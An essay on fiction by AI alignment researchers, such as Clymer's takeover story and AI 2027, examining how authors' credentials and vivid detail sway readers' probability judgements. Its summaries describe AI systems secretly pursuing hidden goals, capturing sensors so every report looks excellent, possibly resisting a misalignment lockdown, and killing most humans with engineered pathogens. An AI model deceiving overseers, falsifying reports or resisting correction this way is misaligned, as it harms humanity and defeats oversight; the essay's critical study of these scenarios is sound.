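# Fiction by AI alignment researchers and the authority readers give it

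## What are these stories, and who writes them?

Some people who work on AI safety also write fiction about AI, including short stories, novels and imagined histories of the next few years. In February 2025, Joshua Clymer published a story called "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years". He was a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In the story, a company called OpenMind trains a model, U3, that comes to do nearly all its research while secretly pursuing goals its makers never intended. By January 2027, only 3% of humanity is alive, and the survivors live under U3's care with no say in what happens next.

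Clymer prefaced the story with a note saying it was not a prediction. The podcast Cognitive Revolution carried the full text, mostly in a synthetic voice, in its episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*. The host, Nathan Labenz, first told listeners what Clymer does for a living, as any host would. But a listener who then believes the story a little more because Clymer works at Redwood is relying on authority, which is a readiness to believe a text because of who wrote it, apart from the reasons it gives. A listener who also supposes that Clymer has seen things at work that outsiders have not is treating the story as an insider forecast, despite Clymer's note. A story can also change minds without a famous name attached, by being vivid and easy to follow, which psychologists call narrative persuasion.

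### Researchers, labs and notes to the reader

An alignment researcher works on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Clymer explained the opposite, misalignment, on the podcast as "your AI agents doing things you don't want them to do." Most alignment researchers work at either safety organisations or frontier labs. Safety organisations, such as Redwood and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are nonprofits or institutes that study or try to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others) are companies that train the most capable models.

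Alignment researchers often move between AI companies and work outside them. Paul Christiano, whose stories come up below, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. In 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Richard Ngo was a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team and then worked on governance at OpenAI, according to the author note to Ngo's *The Gentle Romance*, and is now independent. So an "insider" in this field is often a former one, whose inside knowledge may be a year or two old.

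People also use the phrase "alignment researcher" loosely for this group of writers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was a technology journalist and then OpenAI's policy director. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is a psychiatrist and blogger.

Much of this writing first appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where authors commonly begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident they are in a text and how readers should take it. A disclaimer is the part of such a note that denies or limits a claim, such as Clymer's "not a prediction". Christiano's 2021 story opens with a fuller note, in which he estimates how far the story's assumptions depart from what he expected.

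### From invention to forecast

The works differ in how much their authors want readers to believe. At one end of this range are ordinary short stories and novels, which put the people and their troubles first. Ngo's *The Gentle Romance*, published online by Asimov Press, starts with a man who wears augmented-reality glasses for months without switching on their AI assistant, and follows him toward a wholly virtual life. The story is about love, and readers neither can nor need to check it against actual dates.

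Clark's stories are shorter and odder. They appear under the heading "Tech Tales" at the end of Import AI, his newsletter about AI research, and he closes each with a list of the things that inspired it. *Import AI 467* (2026) has a story told by an AI system that will stop existing once it has taken in a fixed amount of information, so it learns as little as it can. The story in *Import AI 480* (2026) imagines a therapist machine, a second machine that acts as its therapist, and a profession of thousands of people who study the second one's mind. Clark also imagines scenarios like these throughout the rest of the newsletter. In a factual report on a sensor glove from Meta, also in issue 480, he pictures a rogue AI paying people to wear the gloves, then adds that he is not endorsing that future.

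Novels can be set closer to the present. *Red Heart* (2025), by Max Harms of MIRI, is a spy thriller about a Chinese AI project. In *Book review* (2025), the blogger Bayesian Investor reports expecting science fiction but finding that the book borders on historical fiction, because its world differs only slightly from the real 2025 and its publicly available AIs are probably almost the same as the real ones.

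A vignette is a short, concrete story about a possible future, written more to explore it than to entertain. The best-known example is *What 2026 looks like* by Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a safety organisation. In it, he complained that most stories are "written backwards", with the author picking an ending and arranging events to reach it. To avoid this, he wrote a history of 2022, assumed all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year. He stopped at 2026 to collect comments, intending to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc."

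One version of that post is subtitled "Daniel's median future". The median outcome has equal probability on either side of it, while the modal outcome is the single most likely one. Kokotajlo's test for the story was that he knew of no equally detailed path that was clearly more plausible, which describes a mode. The two can be far apart. Suppose an author puts a 20% chance on some event happening in 2027, more than on any other year, but spreads 60% across the 2030s. A story that follows the mode will have the event in 2027, but the author's median date is in the 2030s, so a reader who takes the story's date as the author's expectation will be off by years.

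The illustrative failure story is further along the scale. It starts with an argument about how alignment could fail and adds a course of events to illustrate it. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the model for the type and has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profit or reported crime, but no better at pursuing what people actually care about. The measures and the real goals diverge, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the second, training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because doing so gains it more influence. Once enough of the world runs on such systems, some shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, sets off a chain of failures that nobody can recover from.

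Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) develops a scenario close to the first part at greater length. ("Outer" alignment is the problem of giving a system an objective that captures what people want.) Companies and armies hand over factories, investment and defence to machines whose workings people can no longer follow, so people judge the machines by results and add more sensors and audits to catch any trouble. At the end the machines take over the sensors, and every report is excellent even though the humans are dead or powerless. Neither piece has a hero, and both give almost no dates. Unlike most novelists, Christiano ends this story with a list of ways to vary it, for instance by making society less competent or the pace of change slower.

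Clymer's story belongs here because of its purpose, though it looks different. It includes months and years, a company that resembles real ones, a rival model named Claudius, and a real chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with 50% reliability. A reader could easily mistake these details for those of a forecast. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is a book of argument with a failure story in the middle, about the rise of a fictional AI called Sable.

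The scenario forecast is at the far end. It is a dated narrative that its authors offer as a serious guess about what may happen. The leading case is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their summary, which a forum member called Manuel reposted, they call it "our best guess" and say they based it on extrapolated trends, war games, comments from experts, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. The last two are facts about the authors, so their authority is part of the stated case for believing the text, whereas Clymer's listeners had to supply the authority themselves.

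Readers describe *AI 2027* as both prediction and fiction. Asterisk's editors call it a "detailed, narrative prediction" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Lunt, in *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It*, puts it among "fictional AI doomsday scenarios" and compares it directly with Harms's novel. Both descriptions are fair, because *AI 2027* has an invented company and invented scenes but its authors also intend it as a serious prediction.

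### The authors and their jobs

The table gives each author's position when the work appeared.

| Author | Position at the time | Work | Year | Form | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of alignment research, OpenAI | *What failure looks like* | 2019 | Illustrative failure story | LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum |
| Paul Christiano | Leaving OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | 2021 | Illustrative failure story | LessWrong |
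| Daniel Kokotajlo | Center on Long-Term Risk | *What 2026 looks like* | 2021 | Vignette, close to a forecast | LessWrong |
| Joshua Clymer | Redwood Research | "How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years" | 2025 | Illustrative failure story | X and LessWrong |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors | AI Futures Project; Kokotajlo formerly at OpenAI | *AI 2027* | 2025 | Scenario forecast | Its own website |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | MIRI | Story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | Illustrative failure story | Book |
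| Max Harms | MIRI | *Red Heart* | 2025 | Novel | Book |
| Richard Ngo | Independent; formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | *The Gentle Romance* | 2025 | 22 short stories | Book, Encour Press |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | "Tech Tales" | Ongoing, including 2026 | Very short stories | Import AI newsletter |

No frontier lab published any of these stories. Labenz said that Clymer had written in a personal capacity, and Clark lists his stories among his hobbies in the *About* biography on his website. Harms told a reader online that he works as a researcher at MIRI and then goes home to write stories inspired by the research.

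The dates matter most for Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2021 essay before he had worked at any frontier lab and *AI 2027* after he had left one. Inside knowledge of OpenAI therefore can't explain anything the earlier essay got right.

MIRI's page *Max Harms* says he has worked at the institute since 2017 and describes his research on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to stay under its human operators' control. MATS's profile *Joshua Clymer* says he works on safety cases, structured arguments that a given system is safe enough to use. Both jobs require thinking in detail about how an AI might escape control. Stories about an AI takeover also tend to need a lot of knowledge about diplomacy and how armies behave, but neither job requires much of it.

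### How the practice grew

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, and by 2008 he was putting arguments about AI into stories. In "That Alien Message", from that year, humanity stands in for a fast-thinking mind that deduces a great deal from the little data slower beings send it. His long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which ran from 2010 to 2015, is about reasoning more than AI, but it brought many readers to LessWrong. Because fiction had drawn in part of the community, its members were unlikely to find it strange when its researchers wrote more.

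Christiano's post of 17 March 2019 moved the practice closer to ordinary research. A long argument followed in the comments. Two years later, he wrote that a "broader community of people gradually refining failure stories" had shaped his next story. Kokotajlo called these pieces Christiano's "tales of doom" and thought they were close to what was needed but a little short on detail.

In 2021, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to turn writing these stories into a method. Kokotajlo's *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021) invited people to meet online on 25 and 26 June, after he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts had held a small trial. The workshop was set for a Friday and a Saturday so that people could choose a day depending on whether they considered it work or play. They didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future. Each participant would write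 a plausible future history, read the others' and challenge their weak points with questions such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"

*What 2026 looks like* came out of that workshop and was posted on 6 August. Kokotajlo hoped it would lead others to write more vignettes, and said his employer wanted a collection of them to use in discussing strategy. In October the organisers described the procedure in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021): write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise, and repeat "until realism critiques subside". They wanted to check that abstract views about AI, especially about extinction and safe outcomes, had at least one believable concrete version, and hoped to notice recurring themes.

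Revising a story until criticism subsides is a sensible way to get rid of silly mistakes, but it has two limits. AI Impacts acknowledged the first, that the project had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios, so ten vignettes that end in disaster are no evidence of how likely disaster is. The second is that critics who share most of the author's assumptions may run out of objections well before the story is realistic.

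The project stayed small, with two workshops by the time of the October page. AI Impacts also kept a reading list, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, which sorts works by purpose into vignettes from the project, other works meant to improve understanding of AI's future, and mainstream entertainment. The idea also spread beyond the workshops. In later comments on the old announcement, one person posted an alternate history of 2025 to 2040, and another asked how to start writing essays like Kokotajlo's.

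Ngo began posting stories online in mid-2023, while still at OpenAI. In 2025 the form reached a much wider public. Clymer's story came out in February and *AI 2027* in April. Alexander presented *AI 2027* as the successor to the 2021 essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book followed in September, *Red Heart* in the autumn, and Ngo's collection in December. Ngo explained in *Book Announcement* that most of the collection's 22 stories are revised versions of ones he had already posted online, and that he wrote three for the book.

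Podcast interviews accompanied the books. Harms appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Ngo was interviewed on Manifold, in *Dreamers and Doomers*, and Kokotajlo on a New York Times podcast, in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*. In each case, the host or the show notes named the guest's current or former employer near the start.

The audiences vary greatly in size. Clark counts 70,000 weekly readers of Import AI, so a Tech Tale of a few hundred words may reach more readers than most first novels. *Red Heart* had one review on Goodreads when Lunt reviewed it.

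## Why do alignment researchers write fiction, and what can a story show?

Clymer wrote his story for people who think the idea of an "AI takeover" is insane. In the Cognitive Revolution interview that accompanied the story, he said their gut reaction is to ask whether anybody has ever taken over. He wanted to give them "food for their imagination", because he thinks people don't believe an event could happen until they can picture it. He also hoped to help prevent what he describes. In his preface he compares himself to a mechanic making last-minute checks before Apollo 13 takes off, who will tell you what could go wrong, not how beautiful the stars will look.

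Ngo's reason has more to do with the writer. When introducing a set of stories on LessWrong, Ngo explained that fiction "forces concreteness", both about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it. Some of the stories are about people, some are fables about an idea, and some are what Ngo calls "AI autofiction", told from the point of view of a future AI. An essay about training an AI can leave open what training is like for the AI, if it is like anything, but someone writing a story narrated by that AI has to guess.

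Others hope that writing out a scenario will expose steps that abstract argument skips. A LessWrong contributor made this case after wrongly predicting a large difference between countries with and without Covid lockdowns. The difference was smaller because people grew more careful on their own when they read about crowded hospitals. The forecast had implied a very odd world in which people went to restaurants as usual even though hospitals were full and everyone knew somebody with the virus. This is much easier to notice when writing the restaurant scene than when working with infection rates and doubling times.

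The same contributor saw a similar mistake in early discussions of AI risk. Many were about whether a very capable AI could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. The contributor couldn't recall anyone suggesting that companies would release helpful but limited systems for profit and connect them to the internet themselves, as they later did.

This is weak evidence for writing stories, though. The contributor was only guessing that a detailed scenario would have helped. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had argued in 2015, in ordinary academic prose, that companies would have strong financial reasons to let their AI systems out. A detailed story can also leave out the public's reaction. One reader replied that people often underestimate how much others will react to a danger they can see, and that an AI vignette had made this mistake.

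### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, who writes fiction himself, made the best-known objection to learning about AI from stories in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They reasoned from the films as if from historical cases, even though they didn't believe the films were true. It was as though the war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet much like Earth.

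His main argument is that stories don't use probability distributions. To show how one would read if it did, he wrote a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. Characters can be ignorant, but an author can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event. However unsure, the author has to pick one version of the future, down to the colour of a character's earrings.

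Yudkowsky also argued that starting from a story skips most of the work of forecasting. He measured that work in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities still open. If it takes 100 bits to single out a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, the first 98 narrow an enormous number of possible futures to about four, and only the last two are used to choose among those. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has left the initial narrowing to a scriptwriter who was trying to entertain.

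This may also apply to stories by alignment researchers. Yudkowsky thought it applied to even the most diligent science fiction writers, since they too have to tell a good story. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Kokotajlo's method of writing one year at a time, with no ending in mind, removes some of the pressure to tell a good story, but it still produces only one sequence of events.

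Knowing that fiction isn't evidence isn't much protection against treating it as evidence. When someone cited a character of the novelist Vernor Vinge as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

He thought the worst effect of reading what other people imagined was that readers stopped using their own imaginations. If so, a story may be more useful to its writer than to its readers, because a careful writer considers several things that could happen next, while readers see only the one the writer picks.

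In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010), Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, argued that fiction can give readers insight even if it can't give them much evidence. The insight is often a hypothesis that they had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. People can use this help because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they haven't already thought of every hypothesis. One commenter objected that in a sane world such hypotheses would come from serious analysis of what could happen, not from asking what would make an entertaining story. The participants who wrote the AI Impacts vignettes tried to combine the two approaches by writing stories but judging them on realism.

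### Why added detail is convincing

A story needs details, and details can make an event seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which is more probable, they asked, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement? The second answer was the choice of 85% of the students. It can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

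P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

and judging the combination to be the more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

The psychologists tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training in statistics made more difference. When people rated each statement on a scale, 82% of undergraduates made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

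Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. A second group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, over three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the suspension a cause, as a plot does for its events. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied this to futurists, asking readers how many details their favourite futurist tacks on.

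LessWrong readers have suggested a kinder interpretation of the Istanbul result, which is that some of the first group may not have thought of Poland. If an invasion could realistically have made relations collapse, the second group had learned something useful, and the mistake was the first group's low figure. This would be an example of the insight Wei Dai had in mind. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. But students made the same kind of error even when they saw both statements about Linda, so an overlooked possibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

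Readers of AI fiction are in the same position as the second group. Someone who finishes Clymer's story and thinks a takeover is more likely than before may have noticed a real possibility for the first time or may have been swayed by a well-made plot, and the two probably feel the same.

### Eight steps

Adding detail to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has eight steps, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all eight happen is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An author who is quite sure of every step should therefore still expect the story to go wrong somewhere. If each step is 80% likely, the chance falls to 17%.

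A story about the most likely course of events leaves out unlikely shocks, even when at least one of them will probably happen. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project's reply to early readers of its scenario, uses a hypothetical example with a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Each is more likely not to happen, so none belongs in such a story, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Such shocks would mostly slow AI down, which is part of why the team's median date for advanced AI is later than the date in its story. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms concludes that people will probably look back on the scenario as too fast, because some unlikely event that it left out will have happened.

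Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, took the multiplication much further in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. He considered the darker of AI 2027's two endings, in which AI replaces humanity with tame, human-like creatures by 2035. He supposed that this would take eight separate developments, gave each what he called a generous 5% chance, and assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent. The result is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, and Marcus concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

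The multiplication is correct, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, as the table shows.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Marcus named some of the developments he had in mind, such as making AI agents reliable, but he didn't list eight or explain why each should get 5%. He also gave reasons to doubt the scenario's dates, including a long history of broken promises about AI. Those reasons deserve weight, but they don't lead to any particular number.

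The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose all eight developments depend on whether today's training methods can produce superhuman AI. Say there is a 5% chance that they can, in which case all eight happen, and that otherwise none does. Each development then has a 5% chance, as Marcus assumed, but the chance of all eight is also 5%, more than a billion times his answer. The truth is presumably between these extremes, since AI agents good at research would make several of the later developments easier.

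Marcus also wrote that if one of the developments is late, the whole timeline is delayed. That is a good reason to expect a later date, but in his multiplication, a development that comes two years late counts the same as one that never comes.

Yudkowsky had warned against this kind of calculation years earlier. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, compared with 74% on prediction markets. The early wins were evidence that Silver had misjudged Trump, so they should have raised the odds for the later stages. Yudkowsky added that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic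 can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If a reader gives every stage a 90% chance, splitting the same events into 16 stages instead of eight lowers the total from 43% to 19%.

Multiplying the probabilities is fine as long as each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its top forecasters did this all the time. Others disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

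### Many paths to one outcome

Even with better figures, Marcus would have been calculating the chance of one exact path. People who worry about an AI takeover usually make the broader claim that one of many paths could lead there. The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate ways it could happen, so the outcome is at least as likely as any single story that leads to it.

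Earthquakes are a good example, because the figures have evidence behind them. Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016), in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, reported a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region before 2043. On USGS's *Map of known active geologic faults in the San Francisco Bay region*, each of the major fault systems has its own figure. The six figures are 33%, 26%, 22%, 16%, 8% and 6%, so a large earthquake on any given system is more likely not to happen. If the systems are independent, the chance that all six stay quiet is

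0.67 × 0.74 × 0.78 × 0.84 × 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.28

which leaves a 72% chance of at least one large earthquake. The match with the official figure is partly luck, because that figure also covers smaller faults and unknown ones.

Suppose a seismologist writes a short story about a magnitude 7.1 earthquake on a named fault, early on a Tuesday morning in March 2031. The chance of that exact event is tiny, but a resident who cancelled their earthquake insurance for that reason would be making a bad mistake.

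The comparison doesn't make an AI takeover likely. Seismologists have maps of faults and records of past earthquakes, and nobody has anything similar for takeovers. Adding up the probabilities of separate paths also adds up any overestimates, a problem that a forum user called TFD described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If ten separate routes to disaster each have a true probability of 3%, and someone guesses 6% for each, the total comes to 60% instead of 30%. TFD noted that people seldom do this sum openly. They are more likely to say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave others to imagine the total.

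### Finding gaps

Marcus made a better objection about the five AI systems in *AI 2027*, each far more capable than the last. He thought the scenario didn't really explain how anyone would build the later ones. Readers can check this objection against the text, and the authors can answer it without anyone having to agree on a probability.

Wei Dai found another possible gap. In one branch of *AI 2027*, the company discovers that its system Agent-4 is misaligned and locks the memory bank that its copies share. Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 would let this happen without a fight, since it would know how the company detects misalignment and might be able to read the staff's discussions. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it before publication but kept the scene because he could see a few ways it could make sense. For instance, Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor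 at office politics, or the committee might decide where Agent-4 couldn't see. If *AI 2027* had said only that the company detects the problem and responds, Wei Dai would have had much less to question.

Kokotajlo's answer also shows that coherence is a low standard. He needed only one explanation that might be true, and a capable author can nearly always think of one. But each explanation adds something else that must be true for the story to happen, so an author can remove every apparent contradiction from a story while making it less probable with each fix.

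A coherent story also can't show that its steps would work in the real world. Clymer's engineers teach U3 to forecast by having it predict the events of 2025 from older data. A reader can follow the idea, and it can be consistent with the rest of the story, but finding out how well the training works would take an experiment. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and help establish that an outcome is feasible, but warned that they can be "highly misleading" as the main way to judge its probability.

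Clymer had in mind people who think an AI takeover couldn't happen, and a single believable route is a reasonable answer to them. Readers who already accept that it could happen will want to know how likely it is, and Clymer had to give that number in the interview, outside the story.

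## What do the authors say about the status of their stories?

Clymer opened his story with a short preface, which listeners to the Cognitive Revolution episode hear in a synthetic copy of his voice. He had to keep readers from thinking he expected the events he describes, but also from dismissing them as science fiction. Nearly everything he wrote to prevent one of these mistakes makes the other a little more likely.

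Clymer calls the story "not a prediction" and explains that he doesn't expect AI to progress this fast or to be this "untamable". But he still stands by his account of how a takeover would work, as a conditional forecast. When his interviewer, Lukas Petersson, asked whether things would really play out this way, Clymer answered that if AI caught up with people very quickly and then took over, this was roughly how he imagined it.

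He then adds that the story isn't "pure fantasy" either. He calls it his "worst nightmare", which describes how much he fears these events, and a sample of futures that are both among the most devastating and "disturbingly plausible". The word "devastating" implies that he chose the story partly for how badly it ends, so readers shouldn't treat it as typical of what he expects. "Plausible" is less clear, because one reader may take it to mean a chance of one in a hundred and another a chance of one in three, without realizing that he might have meant something else.

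Just before asking readers not to take the story as a prediction, Clymer writes that thinking about troubling scenarios is part of his job as an AI safety researcher, and compares himself to the Apollo 13 mechanic. He uses the comparison to be candid about why he discusses only what could go wrong. But it also gives readers a reason to believe him, because a mechanic has looked inside the spacecraft.

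In the preface, Clymer doesn't name Redwood or separate the story from it. "Personal capacity" was Labenz's phrase. But Clymer told Petersson that he didn't think he could have published the story while working at a frontier lab, because he would have had to run it by lots of people.

### The numbers Clymer left out

In the interview, Clymer put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40% and gave about a 30% chance that AI would be broadly competitive with humans within a year, which is roughly the pace of his story. Neither number is in the preface. He said a takeover was plausible but not likely, and he called the fast progress plausible too. By "plausible", then, he meant a chance of roughly 30% to 40%, which is higher than a reader might guess from the word.

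These figures limit how likely the story can be. It needs both fast progress and a takeover, so it can't be more likely than the fast progress alone, at 30%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

or 12%. They probably aren't independent. Clymer's main reason for optimism was that people who try hard to prevent misalignment should be fairly successful, and fast progress would give them less time to try. That suggests a figure above 12%. But it would cover every takeover that follows fast progress, and a story with a war over Taiwan and glass domes for the survivors is only one of them.

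These numbers are easy to mix up. At the end of the interview, Petersson hoped not to see "what you speculated in just a 40% chance", apparently treating Clymer's probability of any takeover as the probability of this particular one.

Clymer was also more open in the interview about which details he had made up. U3 kills most people with pathogens that include mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, to which living things may have no immunity. The idea comes from a real warning by biologists. Clymer said the biologists thought mirror life was probably at least ten years away, and some people he knew thought the US government could develop it in three years. In the story, U3 takes about four months. Clymer, who isn't a biologist, called the weapon "just an example". Readers who look up mirror life and find that scientists do worry about it may trust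 the four-month timeline more than they should.

Clymer said that writing the story made him realise that people he cares about might not live through such events, and he set about buying a bio shelter. He evidently meant "plausible" literally, though this doesn't contradict "not a prediction", since people often prepare for events they don't expect.

### Christiano's percentiles

At the top of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano says that alignment is harder in the story than he expects, society handles AI more competently than he expects, and the outcome is worse than he expects. He guesses that the story is at the "10-20th percentile" on each of these. For the first, this means he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that alignment turns out to be even harder than in the story.

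The percentiles show readers the direction in which the story departs from Christiano's expectations. Readers who object that real governments would never be this well organised can see that he agrees. But the percentiles don't give a probability for the whole story. If the three were independent and the story were at the 15th percentile on each, the chance of a future at least as extreme in all three ways would be 0.15³, or about 0.3%. They clearly aren't independent, because hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes one less likely.

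Christiano is just as open about the choices he made for convenience. The machines in his story keep trying to make things look good to people, as their developers trained them to, so inner alignment (getting a system to adopt the objective its developers trained it on) is a surprisingly small problem in the story. He notes that some people, for example at MIRI, would find this kind of failure extremely implausible. He chose it partly because he particularly cares about outer alignment and partly because it keeps the story simpler. He also guesses that the change from a slightly weird world to one transformed by AI would take between 3 and 30 years, and admits that the three-year version he tells "feels a bit fast".

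Christiano presents his story as a draft, the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories, and expects to revise it. Clymer's preface is better written, but readers will learn more about what the author believes from Christiano's.

### Notes on more conventional fiction

Clark, Ngo and Harms write fiction that readers are less likely to mistake for a forecast, and they say less about its status. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) introduces "a fictional story" that tries to work out what a good singularity might look like, where the singularity is a point at which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. The label is useful because the rest of the issue is a lecture he gave at Oxford on much the same subject, how to deal with the success of AI. Clark also attaches lists of inspirations to his Tech Tales. Readers can learn from them where an idea came from, but not whether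 he thinks it will happen.

Ngo describes his stories as explorations of possible futures and warns that the ones narrated by AIs usually assume more technical knowledge. He gives no probabilities, though a fable such as "The Ants and the Grasshopper" doesn't need one.

Harms discussed the premise of his novel *Red Heart* in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, before the book came out. In *AI 2027*, China begins nationalising its AI research in mid-2026. Harms wrote that this "could happen" and that his novel was "an exploration of this idea", but he guessed that China would be content to stay slightly behind for a while. He thought nationalisation more plausible by early 2027. Readers of the essay can compare the novel with what Harms expected.

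In the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that nobody can predict the exact route to disaster, so they predict only the ending of their story about Sable, which they expect if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. Clymer would defend his route as a rough guide to how a takeover might go, but he doesn't expect events to reach the end of it. All three can truthfully call their stories "not a prediction", although Clymer disagrees with the other two about whether humanity is likely to survive.

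### How much of *AI 2027* is a best guess?

Unlike Clymer, who said from the start that he didn't expect his story to happen, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to make predictions that people could check years later. In the foreword to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project team wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy" and added that the scenario was not a recommendation. But they also called their task impossible, and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. In an introduction that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo described the team as "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

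In a box at the end of the scenario's 2026 section, the team explains that its "best guess" is much better grounded up to that point than afterward. Through 2026, the authors could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AIs in the story greatly speed up AI research, so the trends change and the guesses become less reliable.

Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, discussed more of the story with Daniel Filan in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team tried to choose what it thought most likely for the main points, then had to fill in details it knew were unlikely. The table combines his answers with the material in the box.

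| Part of the scenario | What the authors thought of it |
|---|---|
| AIs become misaligned and the government gets involved | Most likely course of events |
| AIs go from research engineers to better than all humans at everything during 2027 | Roughly their median guess, but perhaps up to five times slower or faster (five years or ten weeks) |
| The AIs' exact goals | Perhaps 10% or 20% likely, as Lifland remembers it |
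| Misaligned AI kills nearly everyone | Many authors put the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans close to 50%; Lifland puts it below 50% |
| The AIs wait about two years after becoming superintelligent | Little thought about the exact timing |

Readers of the darker ending are most likely to remember the bioweapon that kills almost everyone in 2030. Yet many of the authors thought it about as likely that a misaligned AI would leave some people alive. They had to pick one version, as Yudkowsky did in his parody, and here the choice looks like a statement of what they believed.

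Lifland also thought the scenario was probably too normal and had too few unlikely shocks, which stories about the most likely course of events tend to omit. He said that perhaps the team should have included more, but that critics would then have attacked each one as absurd.

The team thought the "race" ending, in which the AIs take over, was the more likely of the two, though readers can easily take two endings presented side by side as equally likely. Lifland gave several reasons for writing both, including a worry that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was. In the "slowdown" ending, humanity is lucky several times. The team tried to write a version in which people slow down for longer and rely less on luck, but couldn't make it realistic. In his essay, Harms called the slowdown an exercise in hope and argued that authors need to flag such exercises.

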